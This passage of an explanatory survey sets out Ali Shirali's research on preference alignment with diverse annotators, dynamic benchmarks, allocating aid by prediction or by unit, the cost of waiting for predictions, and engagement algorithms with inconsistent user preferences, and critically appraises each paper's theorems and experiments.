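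In every unanimous case in this example, one of the annotators has chosen against their own preference. Type A does so more often because its preference is slightly weaker, and this difference in frequency is the only evidence in these cases about which type cares more, so the estimate is sensitive to ordinary mistakes. If each annotator also pressed the wrong button 1% of the time, y₂'s share of unanimous cases would fall from 73% to 57%, and the fitted gap from 0.5 to about 0.15. Unanimity also becomes rarer as the number of types grows. Even if one annotator from each of ten types chose at random, all ten would agree only 0.2% of the time.

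Theorem 6.2 shows that when there are more than three types, any consistent direct loss of this form must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. Such a loss can't be sample-efficient, in the sense of learning from all the labeled data.

For a consistent loss, the average slope must be zero at the correct gap, whatever the types' rewards are. The proof applies this condition to four types, one practically certain to choose y₂ and another practically certain to choose y₁. The types then almost always disagree, and only the choices of the remaining two vary. The slopes can cancel for every combination of those two types' choice probabilities only if the slope is zero in each case of disagreement, which means those cases have no effect on training. The argument requires two types to guarantee disagreement and two more to vary, so it doesn't apply to populations with two or three types.

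The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry choices and equally common types. It also assumes that the loss is an average over labeled pairs and depends on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give them. The theorem doesn't cover methods that use another trained model. Corrected DPO is one such method, since it uses the trained model J, but it is only approximate.

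Shirali and colleagues suggest a more practical method. Developers can fit a separate reward model to each type's choices, average the models' scores, relabel the comparisons according to that average, and run DPO on the new labels. This procedure is consistent and uses all the data, provided that developers can learn each type's rewards. It also avoids reinforcement learning. Each reward model is trained only on its own type's choices, so the types don't have to label the same pairs. However, developers must train and store an additional model for each type.

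Very strong preferences remain hard to measure, even with separate models. A member of the offended minority would choose y₂ over y₁ about once in 36,000 comparisons. To estimate such a large gap from a realistic amount of data, developers would need comparisons with responses that this group rates between the two.

### Experiments with simulated annotators

Shirali and colleagues first tested their methods in a simulation with 40 prompts and 40 possible responses to each, numbered around a circle. It had three equally common types of annotator. One type's favorite response had the same number as the prompt, another's was 10 places before it, and the third's was 10 places after it. Each type's reward fell linearly with distance from its favorite until it reached zero. The reference policy gave all responses equal probability.

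The optimal policy favored responses about 10 places from the prompt's number, on either side. DPO favored responses near the prompt's number, largely following the Borda count. Corrected DPO with α = 1 favored the same two regions as the optimal policy, and larger values of α favored them more strongly. The loss that uses only unanimous cases came close to the optimal policy, with small deviations that the researchers attribute to limited data and imperfect optimization. Values of α above 1 worked well in practice, though the theory gives no reason to prefer them.

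For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of prompts with pairs of chatbot responses. They replaced the human labels with choices by three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts, counting the prompt and response together. The baseline methods, standard reward learning and DPO, used one label per pair from a randomly chosen type. The alternative used the unanimous-case loss, both to train a reward model and to train a policy directly. The researchers measured how often each model's ranking of the two responses in a test pair matched the ranking by true average reward.

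| Method | One label from a random type | Unanimous labels from all types | Gain across five training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% | 1.9 to 6.6 points |
| Direct alignment | 67.4% | 71.7% | 1.0 to 8.7 points |

The unanimous labels gave better results for both methods in all five runs, each with a different random seed. The comparison favors them, however, because the researchers kept drawing new choices for each pair from all three types until all three agreed, then used the agreed choice as the label. This gave both datasets the same number of usable pairs, but each unanimous pair required at least three labels and often many more. Real annotators would not provide fresh, independent answers on request. With the same total number of labels, training with the unanimous-case loss would have used far fewer pairs, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would still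 have done better.

Length is also much easier to learn than most of what people disagree about, and the simulated choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Even so, direct alignment matched the average reward 22 percentage points less often than the reward models did, with either kind of label. That gap is about five times the gain from accounting for different types. Shirali and colleagues did not test corrected DPO, the method that requires the least from annotators, on the language model, so the only evidence for it comes from the artificial world.

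## Shirali's models of benchmarks, allocation of aid and engagement algorithms

Annotator disagreement also matters in Shirali's model of benchmarks, where it appears as label noise. His model of engagement algorithms divides users into types, as the alignment paper does. His two papers on allocating aid involve neither annotators nor conflicting preferences.

### Benchmarks built from a model's mistakes

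A benchmark is a shared test for comparing models. Most benchmarks are fixed, so a model can score well and still fail on kinds of examples that the test rarely includes. In a dynamic benchmark, annotators look for examples that the current model gets wrong, researchers train the next model on them, and the cycle repeats. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), Shirali, Abebe and Hardt studied how far this process can reduce errors.

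In each round of their basic model, model builders first produce a classifier, a model that assigns labels, which is wrong on at most a share ε of the current data. Annotators then find all the examples it gets wrong. The next round's data are an equal mixture of the original data and the errors from each round so far. At the end, each example gets the label that most of the classifiers assign to it.

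If the builders could always reach zero error on the current data, no classifier would repeat an earlier one's mistake. At most one of any three classifiers would be wrong about a given example, so their majority vote would be perfect.

When ε is small but not zero, mistakes can occasionally overlap. Suppose the original data are representative of all the examples that matter. Half of the second round's data are the first classifier's errors, so the second classifier is wrong on at most a fraction 2ε of those errors. The first classifier is wrong on at most a fraction ε of all examples, so both are wrong on at most 2ε². The same reasoning gives 3ε² and 6ε² for the other two pairs, so the majority vote is wrong on at most 11ε² of all examples, or 0.11% when ε is 1%. Theorem 3.4 in the paper states the general result that the error after three rounds is of order ε², plus an extra term if the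 original data are unrepresentative.

More rounds can't guarantee an error below order ε², because for any number of rounds and any weighting of the data and votes, Theorem 3.5 gives a case in which the error is at least ε²/8. The error persists because a later classifier can forget what was learned in an earlier round. By the twentieth round, the data have 20 equal parts, so a classifier with a total error of 5% could get one whole part wrong and lose everything learned in that round. Later rounds might still reduce the error by a constant factor, and the theorem doesn't show that such cases are common.

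Label noise is a further problem. Suppose a task has two possible labels, and 10% of the examples have labels that amount to coin tosses. Any classifier will get about half of these wrong, or 5% of all examples. If it also gets 1% wrong for ordinary reasons, five in six of the errors that annotators find will come from the randomly labeled examples, and almost half of the second round's data will be noise. Theorem 3.6 shows that this happens whenever the share of random labels exceeds ε, and that it can last for many rounds. Classifiers trained on such data may do unexpectedly badly on examples that have clear answers.

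Shirali and colleagues say annotator disagreement is one source of this noise. In their model, a contested example has no right answer, whereas the alignment paper treats disagreement as a sign that people want different things. The difference matters in practice because a search for a model's errors will tend to turn up contested examples.

A more elaborate design reduces the error further. Researchers run a three-round benchmark, ask annotators to find the errors of its majority vote, and add those errors to the data for another three-round run. After three such runs, they take a majority vote of the three majority votes. This reduces the error to order ε³, so with ε at 1%, errors are on the order of one in a million instead of one in ten thousand. A lower bound of ε³/2 shows that the design can't guarantee the ε⁴ that squaring the error twice would give. The design requires nine rounds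 of annotation in sequence, because teams working separately might find the same errors. A third layer would require 27 rounds, and the researchers knew of no real dynamic benchmark with more than 20.

To see whether progress stalls outside specially constructed cases, they simulated the basic design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. They trained one classifier and kept only the examples it got right, so that a perfect solution existed. They then trained a series of new classifiers, giving more weight to examples that earlier ones had missed. The error of these classifiers' majority vote, averaged over 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, never reached zero. No annotators took part, so the simulations don't show what people could achieve by inventing new kinds of examples.

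Wallace, Williams and colleagues had already run 20 rounds of data collection in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021). Paid annotators wrote statements that did or did not follow from one of ten short passages. One group wrote without seeing a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. For the first four rounds, the first group's data produced the most accurate models. By round 20, on a test written by experts, a model trained on the third group's data made 26% fewer errors than one trained on the first group's. It was 84.4% accurate, compared with 93.2% for people, and progress was leveling off. On two tests unrelated to the ten passages, all three kinds of data gave similar results.

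The gains after round three are consistent with the theory. In the theory, one round reveals all of a model's errors, while each round of the experiment produced only 550 examples. Wallace and colleagues also had other annotators check the labels and dropped examples without strong agreement, which removed much of the noise that causes problems in the theory. They discarded 37% of the third group's examples and 30% of the first group's. This difference would be expected if searching for errors turns up examples that people label differently, though harder sentences could also explain it.

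The language models in that experiment are long out of date, but researchers still build tests from model failures. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), has 544 prompts that are easy for people and on which a leading model's failure is surprising. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant. The exam only measures models, whereas a dynamic benchmark also trains the next model on the errors. Google also announced a public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. The contestants' job resembles that of the annotators in Shirali's model, but again there are no rounds of retraining.

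### Predicting individual need or targeting whole units

Public agencies increasingly use predictions to decide who gets scarce help, such as support for students at risk of dropping out. In *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) compare this with the cruder method of sending help to whole units, such as the worst-off schools or neighborhoods.

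In their model, each person has a welfare between 0 and 1, and help raises it by a fixed amount, δ, up to the maximum of 1. People above 1 − δ are called "well-off" because they can't gain the full amount. The planner wants the largest total gain in welfare. One option is to pay a fixed price to predict everyone's welfare perfectly and spend the rest of the budget on the worst-off people. The other is to skip the predictions and help everyone in the units with the smallest shares of well-off people.

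Suppose there are 100 schools of equal size, and 40% of all students are well-off and would gain nothing from help. The share of well-off students rises in equal steps from 10% at the neediest school to 70% at the least needy. If the budget covers every student in ten schools, spending it on the ten neediest wastes about 13% of it, because about 13% of their students are well-off. Perfect predictions of which students need help would waste nothing, but they aren't worth buying if they cost more than 13% of the budget. The paper's formula gives the following break-even prices.

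| Well-off students, neediest to least needy school | Share of all students the budget could help | Break-even price of prediction, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 70% | 10% | 13% |
| 30% to 50% | 10% | 31% |
| 10% to 70% | 50% | 25% |

When schools are more alike, a student's school reveals less about that student's need, so individual predictions are worth more. A larger budget also makes them worth more, because the planner has to move on to less needy schools. A fixed price for prediction is also easier to afford with a larger budget.

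School staff can often tell which students are doing best. In the first row, if staff left out the top fifth of students in each school, the budget would cover 12 or 13 schools. Fewer than a fifth of the students in each of those schools are well-off, so every student who got help would gain the full amount, and any money spent on predictions would be wasted.

Theorem 4.5 extends the result to units that are unequal in any pattern, with inequality measured by the Gini index. The results are similar when the benefit of help declines gradually with welfare, and when the planner has to estimate the units' statistics from samples. The "only if" in the title depends on a demanding standard, under which one method dominates another if it does at least as well for every pattern of units under consideration. Theorem 5.2 shows that prediction usually fails to meet this standard unless inequality is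 low, because targeting units does better for some pattern. Prediction could still be the better choice in a particular city with moderate inequality.

This model considers only the total gain, so a struggling student in a thriving school may get nothing. The model also leaves out help that benefits a whole unit at once, such as hiring more teachers.

*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) adds privacy and the cost of data to the model. Receiving an anti-poverty benefit can reveal that a person is poor, so Jacobsen and Kohli require a form of differential privacy. The planner tells each person separately whether they will get help, and one person's data can have only a small effect on what everybody else is told. Targeting units does better when budgets are small, data are expensive, average welfare is low, inequality is high and individual welfare is hard to predict.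 The strength of the privacy protection has little effect on which method is better, and the loss it causes becomes negligible in large populations.

### The cost of waiting

Better predictions can also take more time. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, model a planner who observes a group of people over several periods. Each person has a fixed probability, p, of "failing" in any period, for example by dropping out of school or losing their home. In each period, everyone who remains may show a warning sign, and people with a higher p are more likely to show one. The planner ranks people by how many signs they have shown.

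Waiting improves the estimate of each person's risk, but the people at greatest risk tend to fail before help arrives. If half the group have a 50% chance of failing in each period and the other half have a 10% chance, then after three periods 87.5% of the high-risk half have failed, compared with 27% of the others.

Even the ranking of the remaining people can get worse, because they are more alike and therefore harder to tell apart. According to Theorem 3.1, which relies on several approximations, the ranking can improve after period t only if

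(variance of p) / (1 − mean of p)² − (a term of order 1/√t) < C / t

The mean and variance are those of the people who remain, and C is a constant. The right-hand side, which represents the benefit of one more observation, shrinks over time. The condition fails sooner when risk is more unequal.

For a planner who must spend the whole budget at once, Theorem 4.3 gives a time after which further waiting can't help. It assumes that help always works, so that nobody who receives it fails later. With T periods, N people and enough money to help B of them, the limit is

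T/2 + ( G/4 + (γ + 1/γ)/4 + 1 ) · ( (γ + 1) · ln(N/B) + 1 )

γ (greater than 1) describes how readily risk produces warning signs. G is smaller when risk is more unequal, and it is zero when every value of p is equally common. The limit is about period 63 when there are 100 periods, γ is 2, G is zero and the budget covers a tenth of the people. It falls to 55 if the budget covers half of them. It rises to 83 if the budget covers a tenth but risk is more equal, with G at 10.

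Shirali and colleagues conclude that planners rarely need to wait past the halfway point, but the formula supports this only when there are many periods. With 12 monthly periods and the first set of numbers, the limit is about 19, which is after the last period, so the theorem doesn't rule out any amount of waiting.

Their simulations are more informative about short horizons. The researchers let the planner spread spending over time and found the best plan with an algorithm whose running time doesn't depend on the number of people. Only the starting distribution of risk came from data, a US study that followed students from 1988 and recorded who dropped out. The researchers assumed that help always works and that each person's risk stays constant. The best plan spent earlier when the budget was larger or risk was more unequal. The case for acting early is stronger if risk rises over time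 and becomes more unequal, which they think is common.

A small budget therefore has opposite effects in the two papers. It is a reason to do without predictions when they cost money, but it can be a reason to wait when predictions take time, because the planner has to pick out the few people at greatest risk.

### Steering an engagement algorithm

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users of a recommender system or chatbot whose behavior doesn't always reflect what they want. Each user has a deliberate "system 2" that decides whether to engage with an item and an impulsive "system 1" that determines how long the engagement lasts. The algorithm maximizes total engagement.

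One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. They listen longer when the singer's music is playing, although they value the calm music more. Other users do value the singer's music more. The algorithm has no direct information about a user's type, so it starts with each type's share of the population and updates its estimate each time the user accepts or refuses an item.

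Shirali treats this as a Stackelberg game, in which leaders commit to a strategy and a follower chooses the best response to it. The users lead by deciding how often to accept each kind of item, and the algorithm follows. If enough users resist the singer's music, the algorithm plays calm music from the start. Otherwise it begins with the singer, and a user who wants calm music has to refuse the singer's music to reveal that preference.

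Suppose that calm music is worth 10 per step to this user and the singer's music 8. The user multiplies the value of each further step by γ, which is less than 1, and so looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Always accepting the singer is worth 8/(1 − γ). Refusing once gives nothing at first and then 10 at every later step, which is worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better only if γ is above 0.8, a horizon of more than 5 steps. In general, the critical horizon is

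r(calm) / ( r(calm) − r(singer) )

where r is the item's reward for the user. Users with a shorter horizon keep accepting the singer's music, and their total loss grows with every step. Users with a longer one lose only a fixed amount. If the singer's music were worth 9.5, the critical horizon would be 20 steps, but the user would then lose only 0.5 per step by giving in. The burden is therefore greatest when there is least to gain per step.

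A button for expressing disinterest shortens the critical horizon, even if pressing it takes a little effort. Without the button, the algorithm can't distinguish a user who accepts the singer's music from a fan. Pressing it lets the user reveal their type and still listen some of the time. If the singer's music holds this user twice as long as calm music does, the user can accept it almost half the time and calm music will still bring the algorithm more engagement. The user then gets about 4 from the music in the first step, minus the effort of the click, instead of nothing. If that effort counts as 1, the critical horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5, and if it counts as almost nothing, to about 3.

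The paper has no experiments. Its main results cover only two kinds of items and assume that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm knows each type's strategy. Shirali points out that platforms could reduce the burden by pursuing a goal other than engagement, such as users' long-term benefit, though this is harder to measure.

Unlike the types in the alignment paper, the types here describe what a person wants in a particular session. The same listener can therefore belong to another type in the evening, and the algorithm can adapt to each user instead of following one policy for everyone. The paper also casts doubt on an assumption behind preference training, that choices reflect what people value. Shirali also gives the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings while delaying real progress. If annotators chose such responses on impulse,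 a developer who averaged their rewards perfectly would still train the model toward the wrong goal.
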